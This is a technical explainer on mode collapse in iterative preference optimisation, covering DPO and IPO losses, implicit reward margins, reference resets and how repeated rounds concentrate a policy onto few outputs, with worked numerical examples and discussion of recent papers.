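# Mode collapse in iterative preference optimisation: why reward margins fall and preference pairs stop being informative

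## The training loop and the numbers it reports

Iterative preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge marks one as better and another as worse, and a training step makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The updated model then writes the answers for the next cycle. Developers use the method late in training, once a model can follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, accurate or safe.

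Over many cycles, the model can settle on a few near-identical answers that the judge scores highly, which is known as mode collapse. The two answers in a comparison then hardly differ, so the model learns little from comparing them. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, described this in their training logs, where the "reward margin" between better and worse answers first widened and later dropped sharply, and the model's accuracy at telling the two apart collapsed. Such curves are easy to misread because "reward margin" can mean either of two quantities, one of which returns to zero whenever training switches to a new baseline.

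### One round

Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, because they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. For a prompt $x$, the policy gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. One cycle of sampling, judging and training is called a *round*.

Take an invented prompt: "Suggest a name for a bakery by the harbour." The policy writes four answers, and a judge scores them out of ten:

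- "Tide and Rye": 8
- "The Salty Crust": 7
- "Harbour Loaf": 6
- "Bread Shop": 3

The training script takes the top answer as the chosen response, $y_w$ (w for winner), and the bottom one as the rejected response, $y_l$ (l for loser). These two responses and the prompt form a preference pair. The script does the same for thousands of other prompts, trains the policy on all the pairs, and starts again with the updated policy. Pairs built from answers the current policy has just generated are called fresh pairs, and such data is called on-policy.

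The judge can be a person, a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), another language model or a formula. Cha and Cho used a second language model as the judge and preferred whichever answer it gave the higher probability. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a case with no outside judge, in which an answer's reward is the log-probability that the current policy gives it.

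Yuan and colleagues described an early form of the loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), where one model both wrote the answers and graded them. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) sets out the steps. In round $t$, the model writes $k$ answers per prompt and scores them. The script keeps pairs in which one answer scored strictly higher than the other, and training on those pairs produces the model for round $t+1$.

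Later versions differ mostly in how they build the pairs. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the simplest method, in which a reward model picks the winner from two independent samples per prompt. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Qwen2, a family of open-weight models, sampled several answers and paired the most preferred with the least preferred. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) added an answer from a stronger teacher model to the candidates and kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least a set amount.

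The size of a round varies even more. Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds, each on its own third of the prompts. Cha and Cho ran 2,000, each with 128 new answers to a single prompt (the word "The"), 64 pairs and 16 weight updates. A curve plotted "by iteration" may therefore have three points or 2,000, and a sharp drop may look different on each.

### From judgements to a loss

Most of these loops train with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for a single pass over a fixed dataset. It rests on an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose each answer has an underlying reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ is then

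$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. A difference of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 5 gives it a 99.3% chance. The model has no separate outcome for a tie. As Chen and colleagues note, any difference in strength, however small, makes one answer more likely to be preferred.

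The second ingredient is a penalty for drifting. A policy that chases reward alone can wander into strange text that happens to score well, so the training objective subtracts a charge for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

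Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over answers that the policy writes. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes the objective for a single answer as $r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference has a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 2$, about 0.07. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity by preventing collapse onto single high-reward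 answers.

DPO reaches this objective without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises it has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

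and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt it cancels. What remains for each answer, with the policy in training in place of the ideal one, is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Put the difference between the chosen and the rejected response into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the result is the DPO loss:

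$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

averaged over the preference pairs. Training lowers this loss by raising the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with most force on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Note what is missing from the formula: the judge's scores. Standard DPO uses only the information about which answer won. A pair scored 8 against 3 and a pair scored 8 against 7.9 enter the loss in exactly the same way.

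### Score gap and implicit margin

The score gap is the judge's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. For the bakery pair it is $8 - 3 = 5$. The gap depends only on the two texts and the judge, so it stays at 5 however the policy changes.

The implicit margin is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the reward "implicitly defined" by the policy and its reference, and the implicit margin is that reward for the chosen response minus that reward for the rejected one. To compute it for the bakery pair, suppose that the reference writes "Tide and Rye" with probability 0.02 and "Bread Shop" with probability 0.05, and that after one round of training the policy writes them with probabilities 0.04 and 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$,

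$$0.1 \times \left(\ln\frac{0.04}{0.02} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.05}\right) = 0.1 \times (0.693 + 1.609) \approx 0.23.$$

The loss on this pair has fallen from $-\ln\sigma(0) = 0.693$ to $-\ln\sigma(0.23) = 0.585$.

If the judge's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and training reached its optimum, the implicit margin would equal the difference in underlying reward. Real runs stop well short of that optimum, and a ten-point grading scale uses different units from the underlying reward, so there is no reason to expect 0.23 to approach 5.

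The implicit margin can grow without the good answer becoming more likely. If the probability of "Tide and Rye" had fallen from 0.02 to 0.015 while that of "Bread Shop" fell from 0.05 to 0.005, the margin would still have been about 0.20. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation page for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, the loss typically widens the margin by making rejected answers less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely.

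TRL logs the average implicit margin as `rewards/margins`, computed with the same log-ratios as above. For the variant of DPO that generates its pairs during training, Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* lists both `objective/scores_margin`, the average score gap under the external reward model, and `rewards/margins`, which is again the average implicit margin. The two can move in opposite directions, and published charts do not always specify which one they show.

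### Pair accuracy, on old pairs and on fresh ones

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin, meaning that the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference, so a pair can count as correct while the policy still writes the rejected response more often. This is true of the bakery pair partway through the round, when "Tide and Rye" has a probability of 0.03 and "Bread Shop" 0.04.

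Accuracy also ignores the size of the margin. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one preference dataset and then on a second, and tested it on held-out pairs after each stage. In one run, which covered harmlessness first and helpfulness second, the average margin on the harmlessness pairs rose from 14.07 to 16.93 during the second stage, while accuracy on them rose from 95.6% to 95.9%. Once nearly every pair has a positive margin, accuracy has little room to rise, but the margin can keep growing.

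The choice of pairs matters more than either of these details. Bhandari and colleagues scored a fixed set of answers that other systems or people had written earlier. Accuracy on this set measures whether the policy has learned the judge's ranking of those answers or, on held-out pairs, whether the ranking carries over to similar answers. Because the set never changes, a fall in accuracy means the policy has got worse at ranking it. Cha and Cho measured accuracy on newly generated pairs, which tests whether the policy's implicit reward can separate the answers the policy writes now. This test gets harder or easier as the policy changes.

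Suppose that after many rounds the policy answers the bakery prompt with "Tide and Rye" and "Tide & Rye", and the judge gives them 8.0 and 7.9. The policy may still rank "Tide and Rye" above "Bread Shop" as firmly as ever, so its accuracy on the old pair stays perfect, while its accuracy on the new pair is close to chance. It hasn't lost what it learned earlier, but the new pair is harder to rank. *AIPO* (2024) found a similar difference in real data. Chosen and rejected responses were markedly more alike in pairs made from the policy's own answers than in pairs from other sources.

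### Why each round can start from zero

The reference policy can stay fixed for the whole run or change as the policy is trained. Tsai and colleagues reset it each round to the policy that generated that round's answers. *AIPO* and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* also update it each round. Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO, which Tsai and colleagues use for comparison, keeps the reference fixed.

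A reset has a mechanical effect on the logs. At the start of the round the policy and the reference are the same model, so $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = 1$ for every answer. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and hence every implicit margin is zero, on every pair, whatever the policy learned before. Continuing the bakery example into a second round, with invented probabilities as before:

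| Moment | "Tide and Rye" | "Bread Shop" | Margin, reference reset each round | Margin, original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of round 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| End of round 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| Start of round 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.230 |
| End of round 2 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.322 |

The last column shows that the policy moved in the same direction throughout. Joining the reset curves end to end would obscure this, because the margin would appear to climb to 0.23, drop to zero and recover to less than half its earlier peak.

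Because log-ratios add, a single pair's margin against the original reference can be recovered by summing its margins from each round. At constant $\beta$, 0.230 from the first round plus 0.092 from the second gives 0.322. This doesn't work for averages over fresh pairs, since each round's average covers different answers. Scoring every checkpoint and every batch of fresh pairs against one fixed reference avoids the problem. Bhandari and colleagues do this for their fixed test pairs. They reset the training reference at each stage but always evaluate against the original base model. In another of their runs, the average margin on harmlessness pairs was 0.925 after harmlessness training and 0.707 after later helpfulness training. Measured against the second stage's own reference, the margin would have fallen from 0 to −0.218, which would have hidden that the model still favoured the harmless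 answers more than the base model did.

A script can easily reset the reference by accident. In TRL, if the user supplies no reference model, the trainer uses the model as it stands before training begins. A script that builds a new trainer each round without supplying a reference therefore gets a new one each round. To keep the original, the script has to pass it in explicitly. TRL also has an option, off by default, that blends the policy into the reference at regular intervals (every 512 steps unless changed). With that option on, the reference also changes during a round.

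### How ties count

How accuracy is calculated when the margin is exactly zero matters for collapsed policies. Hugging Face defines `rewards/accuracies` as the proportion of examples in which the chosen response's implicit reward is "higher than" the rejected one's, and an earlier version of its *TRL documentation* uses a ">" sign, so a tie counts as a miss. Bhandari and colleagues give ties half credit, so their untrained base model, with an average margin of 0.000, has an accuracy of 50.0%. Under TRL's definition, the same model compared with itself would score 0%.

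Two identical texts have the same probability under the policy and the same probability under the reference, so a pair of duplicates has an implicit margin of zero (apart from rounding) throughout training, whatever the reference. Training cannot turn such a pair into a success under a strict inequality. If half of the fresh pairs are duplicates and the policy ranks 80% of the others correctly, the strict rule gives an accuracy of 40% and the half-credit rule gives 65%. The policy's ability to rank answers that differ is the same in both cases, even though 40% looks worse than guessing. Anyone comparing accuracy curves between codebases therefore needs to check which rule each one uses, or count the duplicates separately.

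### Mode collapse and consistent quality

Cha and Cho describe mode collapse as a policy converging on a few high-reward sequences at the expense of diversity. More fully, a policy has collapsed when it concentrates on a few near-identical outputs and other good outputs become very rare. The last condition is needed because some prompts, such as 17 times 23, have only one good answer, and a model that always gives the same answer to them has not collapsed.

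The score gap can also shrink because a model has become reliably good in many different ways, without collapsing. Imagine two policies after long training on the bakery prompt. One writes "Tide and Rye" nearly every time. The other spreads its answers over ten quite different names, all of which the judge scores at about 8. Both have a high average score and score gaps close to zero, because neither still produces bad answers to reject.

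The two policies differ in coverage, which Cha and Cho measure with a quantity they call recall. They assume a known distribution $p^*$ of outputs that the model should be able to produce, draw samples from it, and average the log-probability that the model $q$ assigns to them, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[\log q(y)]$. Its counterpart, precision, is the average log-probability under $p^*$ of samples drawn from the model, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log p^*(y)]$.

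Let $p^*$ assign probability 0.1 to each of the ten good bakery names. The collapsed policy puts 0.91 on one name and 0.01 on each of the others, while the varied policy puts 0.1 on all ten. Precision is $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$ for both, because both produce only good names. Recall is −2.30 for the varied policy and about −4.15 for the collapsed one. Computing either measure requires knowing $p^*$, and for an ordinary prompt nobody has the full list of good answers. Cha and Cho could compute recall because they chose the target themselves, first an artificial mixture of eight clusters of points and then the output of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that they declared to be the ground truth.

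## How repeated rounds concentrate the policy on a few outputs

A policy that spreads its answers over ten good bakery names can end up writing only one, even if the judge never makes a mistake. A slight but steady preference for one name is enough if each round builds on the last. This follows from the objective behind DPO, which is average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference.

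### What one round does to the odds

The best policy for that objective, $\pi^*$, is the reference multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. To see why no other policy does better, write the reward in terms of $\pi^*$, as in the derivation of DPO. For any policy $\pi$, the objective then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

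The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

Multiplying a distribution by the exponential of a score is known as exponential tilting. Its effect is easiest to see in the odds between two answers $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

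At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of 0.02 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by 1.22, and a difference of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. Two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference policy.

This formula does not depend on the current policy. If the reference, the rewards and $\beta$ all stay fixed, every round therefore has the same optimum. Later rounds can bring the policy closer to that optimum if the first round did not reach it, but they cannot move the optimum further from the reference.

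### Resetting the reference each round

Many loops reset the reference to the current policy at the start of each round. Each tilt then acts on the result of the previous one, and the exponents add up:

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_t \propto \pi_0\, e^{t r/\beta}.$$

After $t$ rounds, the optimal policy is the one that a single round would produce with a penalty of $\beta/t$. For example, twenty rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.005$. Each round may stay close to its own reference, but nothing limits the total distance from the initial policy.

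Suppose the policy chooses among three bakery names. "Tide and Rye" has an underlying reward of 1.00, "The Salty Crust" 0.98 and "Harbour Loaf" 0.95. A judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model would prefer the first name to the second only 50.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, exact optimisation and a reset each round, the policy's probabilities for the three names change as follows.

| Rounds completed | "Tide and Rye" | "The Salty Crust" | "Harbour Loaf" | Chance that two samples match |
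|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 32.8% | 40.5% | 34% |
| 5 | 56.9% | 31.4% | 11.7% | 44% |
| 10 | 82.0% | 16.6% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.01% | 95% |
| 30 | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 99% |

With a fixed reference, the policy would stay at the second row permanently. With resets, the name that began as the least likely comes to dominate, and by round 20 only one in twenty pairs of samples contains two different names. The first round makes the policy more varied because it takes probability from the name that was initially most likely, so a short run of this loop would look harmless.

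The number of rounds matters as much as the size of the reward difference. After three rounds, the number Tsai and colleagues ran, "Tide and Rye" would have a probability of 42%. Over the 2,000 rounds that Cha and Cho ran, a reward difference of 0.001 would multiply the odds in favour of the higher-reward output by about 485 million if the loop reset its reference every round.

The policy concentrates even faster when its own outputs determine the reward, as in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. With log-probability as the reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is $\pi_t^{1/\beta}$, so an exact round raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and then rescales. At $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities before rescaling, so if three answers started at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first would reach 98% after four rounds.

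The paper treats this concentration as success. It tracks a "policy condition number", the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. Its minimum is 1, reached when the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. An update counts as a failure on a prompt if the top answer's probability is still one half or less, partly because choosing the most likely word at each step can then miss the most likely full answer. Concentration is a reasonable goal for 17 times 23 if 391 is already the model's most likely answer. For the bakery prompt, it is mode collapse, and where the model's most likely answer is wrong, it reinforces the error.

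### Why a fixed reference may still fail

The result for fixed references assumes that each round has a finite optimum, which DPO does not always have. The DPO loss on a pair with implicit margin $m$ is $-\ln\sigma(m)$, which is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. If the judge always picks the same winner, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimises it.

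When labels are noisy, the average loss is lowest at a finite margin. If the judge prefers the first answer 90% of the time, that margin is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, because widening it further adds more loss on the other 10% of labels than it removes on the 90%. At 60%, the best margin is 0.41. At 100%, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so minimising it pushes the policy ever further from the reference. The constant $\beta$ affects how fast the policy moves, but no value of $\beta$ sets a limit on how far.

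Noise-free labels are common in iterative training because a formula or reward model that always picks the higher-scoring output labels a pair the same way every time, however small the score gap.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, analyse the case of one prompt with two answers and a single label, as in some public preference datasets. In this case, the policy that minimises the DPO loss does not depend on the reference at all, however strong the penalty. They add that real runs still reflect the reference because limits such as early stopping and weight decay restrict training. These limits preserve less of the reference's influence in a loop, because each extra round adds more of the training that early stopping had cut off.

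Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation, or IPO, in 2024 to curb this kind of overfitting. In place of DPO's ever-falling loss it uses a squared error,

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

which gives the difference in log-ratios a target. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, and going beyond it raises the loss. According to Hu and colleagues, IPO therefore keeps its tie to the reference even when every pair has a single label.

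A finite optimum can still be very concentrated. At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO optimum multiplies the reference odds by 58 for a 60% preference and by about 3.5 billion for a 90% preference. Hu and colleagues tested a very weak penalty, with a weight of 0.00001, on three answers whose preferences corresponded to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Both DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first answer. Because $t$ rounds with resets amount to one round at $\beta/t$, a long enough loop approaches the weak-penalty limit from any starting value of $\beta$.

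### Between a fixed and a reset reference

Actual training setups often fall between the two extremes. They may blend the old reference with the new policy, or mix fresh answers with stored ones. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, put these choices into one update rule. They consider a single prompt with $K$ possible answers, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$. The reward for an answer is its average win rate against opponents drawn from a sampling distribution $\mu_t$, written $(P\mu_t)_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)$. Each round of IPO then moves the policy to

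$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{\,b\,(P\mu_t)_i}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0.$$

The rule has three settings:

- $\alpha$ controls how far the reference follows the policy. At 0 the original reference stays in place, and at 1 the reference resets fully each round.
- $b$ is the strength of the step. Chen and colleagues write it as $\beta$, but theirs runs opposite to DPO's: a larger value means a weaker penalty. In the notation used so far, $b = 1/\beta$, so DPO's 0.1 corresponds to 10.
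- $\lambda$ is the on-policy share, the weight of the current policy in the sampling distribution. The rest comes from a fixed source $\pi_0$, such as an earlier model.

The role of $\alpha$ is clearest for two answers whose win rates differ by a constant $g$. Let $\rho_t$ be the logarithm of their odds. The update rule gives $\rho_{t+1} = \alpha\rho_t + (1-\alpha)\rho_{\text{ref}} + bg$, which settles at

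$$\rho_{\text{ref}} + \frac{bg}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose $b = 10$, the two answers' win rates differ by 0.2, and the initial reference gives them equal probability. With a fixed reference, the better answer ends up about 7 times as likely as the other. It ends up about 55 times as likely at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 485 million times as likely at $\alpha = 0.9$. At $\alpha = 1$, the ratio grows without limit. If the reference follows the policy only partway, the ratio therefore stops growing eventually, but the policy may have collapsed for practical purposes long before then.

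The entropy-collapse theorem in the paper covers win rates that change as the policy changes. (Entropy, $-\sum_i \pi(i)\log\pi(i)$, measures how spread out a distribution is and is zero when one answer has all the probability.) The theorem applies to preferences with a consistent ranking, in which each answer does at least as well as the next one against every opponent and strictly better against at least one. Bradley-Terry preferences with distinct rewards satisfy this. At $\alpha = 1$, entropy eventually falls in every round and tends to zero, with all the probability going to the top answer. For $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ below 1, the top answer's probability eventually stays above

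$$1 - \left(e^{\,b\lambda\delta/(2(1-\alpha))} - 1\right)^{-1},$$

where $\delta$ is $(1-\lambda)$ times the smallest win-rate difference between neighbours in the ranking, measured against opponents from $\pi_0$. With $b = 10$, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and a smallest difference of 0.2, the bound guarantees 91%. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it comes out negative and guarantees nothing, though the policy may still be concentrated.

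Chen and colleagues argue that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent this concentration, because repeated rounds dilute the influence of any fixed source. The update rule supports only a weaker claim. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the reference's log-odds keep their full weight in the final policy, by the formula for the settling point. A more diverse reference therefore helps, but only by a fixed amount, which a large $b/(1-\alpha)$ can outweigh.

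#### When preferences go round in a circle

A judge may prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, perhaps because it weighs accuracy in one comparison and style in another. There is then no best answer on which to collapse. Chen and colleagues analyse three answers where each beats the next with probability $\frac12 + a$. An even split is a resting point, but it is unstable if

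$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 b^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

A policy that starts near the even split then circles around it without settling. As answer 1 becomes common, the answer that beats it gains probability, followed by the answer that beats that one. If each answer wins 70% of the time against the next and $b = 10$, fully on-policy training oscillates even with a fixed reference. With an on-policy share of one half, it oscillates only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.82. The second term in the corresponding condition for DPO is 16 times as large, so a step one quarter as strong is enough to cause oscillation.

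For any preferences, ranked or cyclic, the policy converges to a single point if

$$\alpha + \frac{b\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\big\|_2 < 1.$$

The norm measures how far the preferences are from all being even, and it is at most $(K-1)/2$. So with four answers and a fixed reference, any $b\lambda$ below 4/3 is safe. A language model has so many possible answers that this general limit is useless unless most comparisons are ties.

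A loop can satisfy the stability condition and still converge to a collapsed policy. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha$ below 1, the condition holds however large $b$ is, yet the final odds contain the factor $e^{bg/(1-\alpha)}$.

#### The HelpSteer simulations

To see how often these patterns arise, Chen and colleagues built preferences from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 answers with scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four answers each. For each pair of answers, they picked one of the five attributes at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. They kept only the 4,924 strongly transitive instances, in which preferences followed a ranking and grew stronger with distance along it, and the 118 cyclic ones.

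They then ran the update rule for 3,000 rounds on each instance, starting from equal probabilities. On the transitive instances, final entropy fell sharply towards zero as either $\alpha$ or $b$ rose. On the cyclic ones, higher values produced larger oscillations on average, though the size varied widely between instances. In one cyclic example, the policy oscillated at $\alpha = 0.9$ with $b\lambda = 0.4$, and also at $\alpha = 0.45$ with $b\lambda = 8$. The patterns remained when they estimated each preference in the example instances from only five simulated comparisons.

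These runs update a list of four probabilities rather than a language model. They support the mathematics for realistic preference strengths, but the update is exact and every answer always keeps some probability. The rate of cycles is weak evidence about real judges, because choosing an attribute at random for each pair itself creates cycles.

### Does on-policy data make collapse worse?

Chen and colleagues advise lowering the on-policy share, among other changes, and they list a larger $\lambda$ as a cause of concentration. Their results support this for cyclic preferences, but the evidence is much weaker for ranked preferences.

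The bound in the paper's own theorem partly conflicts with the claim that a higher on-policy share causes more collapse. Its exponent contains the on-policy share $\lambda$ and also $\delta$, which includes the factor $(1-\lambda)$. The product $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ peaks at $\lambda = 0.5$, so raising the share from 0.5 to 0.9 weakens the guaranteed concentration, and the guarantee disappears as the share approaches 1. The separate factor $\lambda$ does not follow from the update rule, in which the win-rate term has strength $b$ whatever the on-policy share, and the DPO version of the theorem has no such factor. Without it, the guaranteed concentration falls steadily as the on-policy share rises. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect more collapse at a higher share, although a weaker guarantee does not imply less collapse either.

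The main simulations cannot settle the question, because they hold $\lambda$ at 0.5 and vary only $b$ and $\alpha$. When Chen and colleagues varied the on-policy share separately on the transitive instances, a higher share slightly raised the final entropy for both IPO and DPO. However, in one set of DPO runs on a single transitive example with noisy preference estimates, a higher share sped up concentration at moderate settings, which is consistent with the advice.

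Under IPO, the effect can go either way. Suppose three answers have Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The best answer's win rate exceeds the second's by 0.23 when the opponent is either of those two, but by only 0.15 when the opponent is the worst. On-policy sampling brings in stronger opponents as the policy improves, so it separates the top two faster. It also narrows the difference between the bottom two's win rates, from an average of 0.20 against all three opponents to 0.15 against the best.

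The first effect may matter more for language models, which have a few good answers and a very long tail of bad ones. Chen and colleagues prove that, in this setting, shifting the samples towards better answers always widens the gaps among the good ones in a single round of IPO. Simulations with four answers would not show this well because they have no long tail.

For DPO, there is another reason to doubt the advice. The same paper proves that when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the DPO optimum does not depend on which answers the loop samples, as long as every answer has some chance of appearing. The on-policy share then has no effect on the final policy, and resetting the reference causes all of the collapse. But real loops draw finite samples, and a collapsed policy may never produce the rare answers that would correct it, so mixing in older data could still help.

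### Popular answers and expected reward

The calculations so far apply to the optimum of each round. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training instead, and drop the penalty. They ask what happens when a policy simply maximises its average reward by small gradient steps. The average weights each answer's reward by the answer's own probability, and so does its gradient. If $a_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, meaning its reward minus the current average, then

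$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

An answer's update signal is thus its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so the more probable of two equally good answers grows faster. For example, let three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The first has an update signal of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$ and the second has $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, so the first pulls ahead. Exact tilting would have left the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

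Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is unavoidable, even with equal rewards and whatever the exploration method or regularisation, but their equation supports a narrower claim. If all answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and no answer gains. In the example, each good answer's advantage equals the probability of the bad one, so the drift slows as the bad answer disappears. A KL penalty with a fixed reference also changes the optimum to the tilted distribution, in which equally good answers keep their reference odds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse, but say that it needs careful tuning. Their argument is strongest when the penalty is weak. It concerns methods that follow the gradient of average reward, so it does not carry over directly to DPO, although in DPO too a common answer appears in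 more of the fresh pairs.

Their proposed fix, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which they estimate from its frequency in a group of samples. They added it to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others from the same group. In a grid world with four equally good regions, plain GRPO settled on one region, while the modified version covered all four. The modified version's distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for plain GRPO.

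The fix aims to make each output's probability proportional to its reward. For the three bakery names, with rewards of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.95, the target probabilities are 34%, 33% and 32%, whereas twenty rounds with resets gave the first name 97%. But subtracting 0.9 from every reward changes the targets to 43%, 35% and 22%, even though the preferences between the names stay the same. Pairwise comparisons determine only differences in reward, so anyone applying the fix to a loop that learns from preferences would first have to choose a zero point for the rewards.

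### When the reward model changes too

All of this assumes a judge with fixed preferences. Some loops also retrain the reward model on comparisons between the policy's latest answers, which is common in iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With a reset reference, the exponents then add up over the successive reward models:

$$\pi_t \propto \pi_0\, e^{(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_t)/\beta}.$$

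Errors in the reward model accumulate across rounds, along with real differences in quality. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5 for three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$, the answer's odds rise by a factor of about 3.3 million. Correcting the reward model in the fourth round stops the growth but does not reverse the earlier increase. With a fixed reference, the next optimum would depend only on the corrected model.

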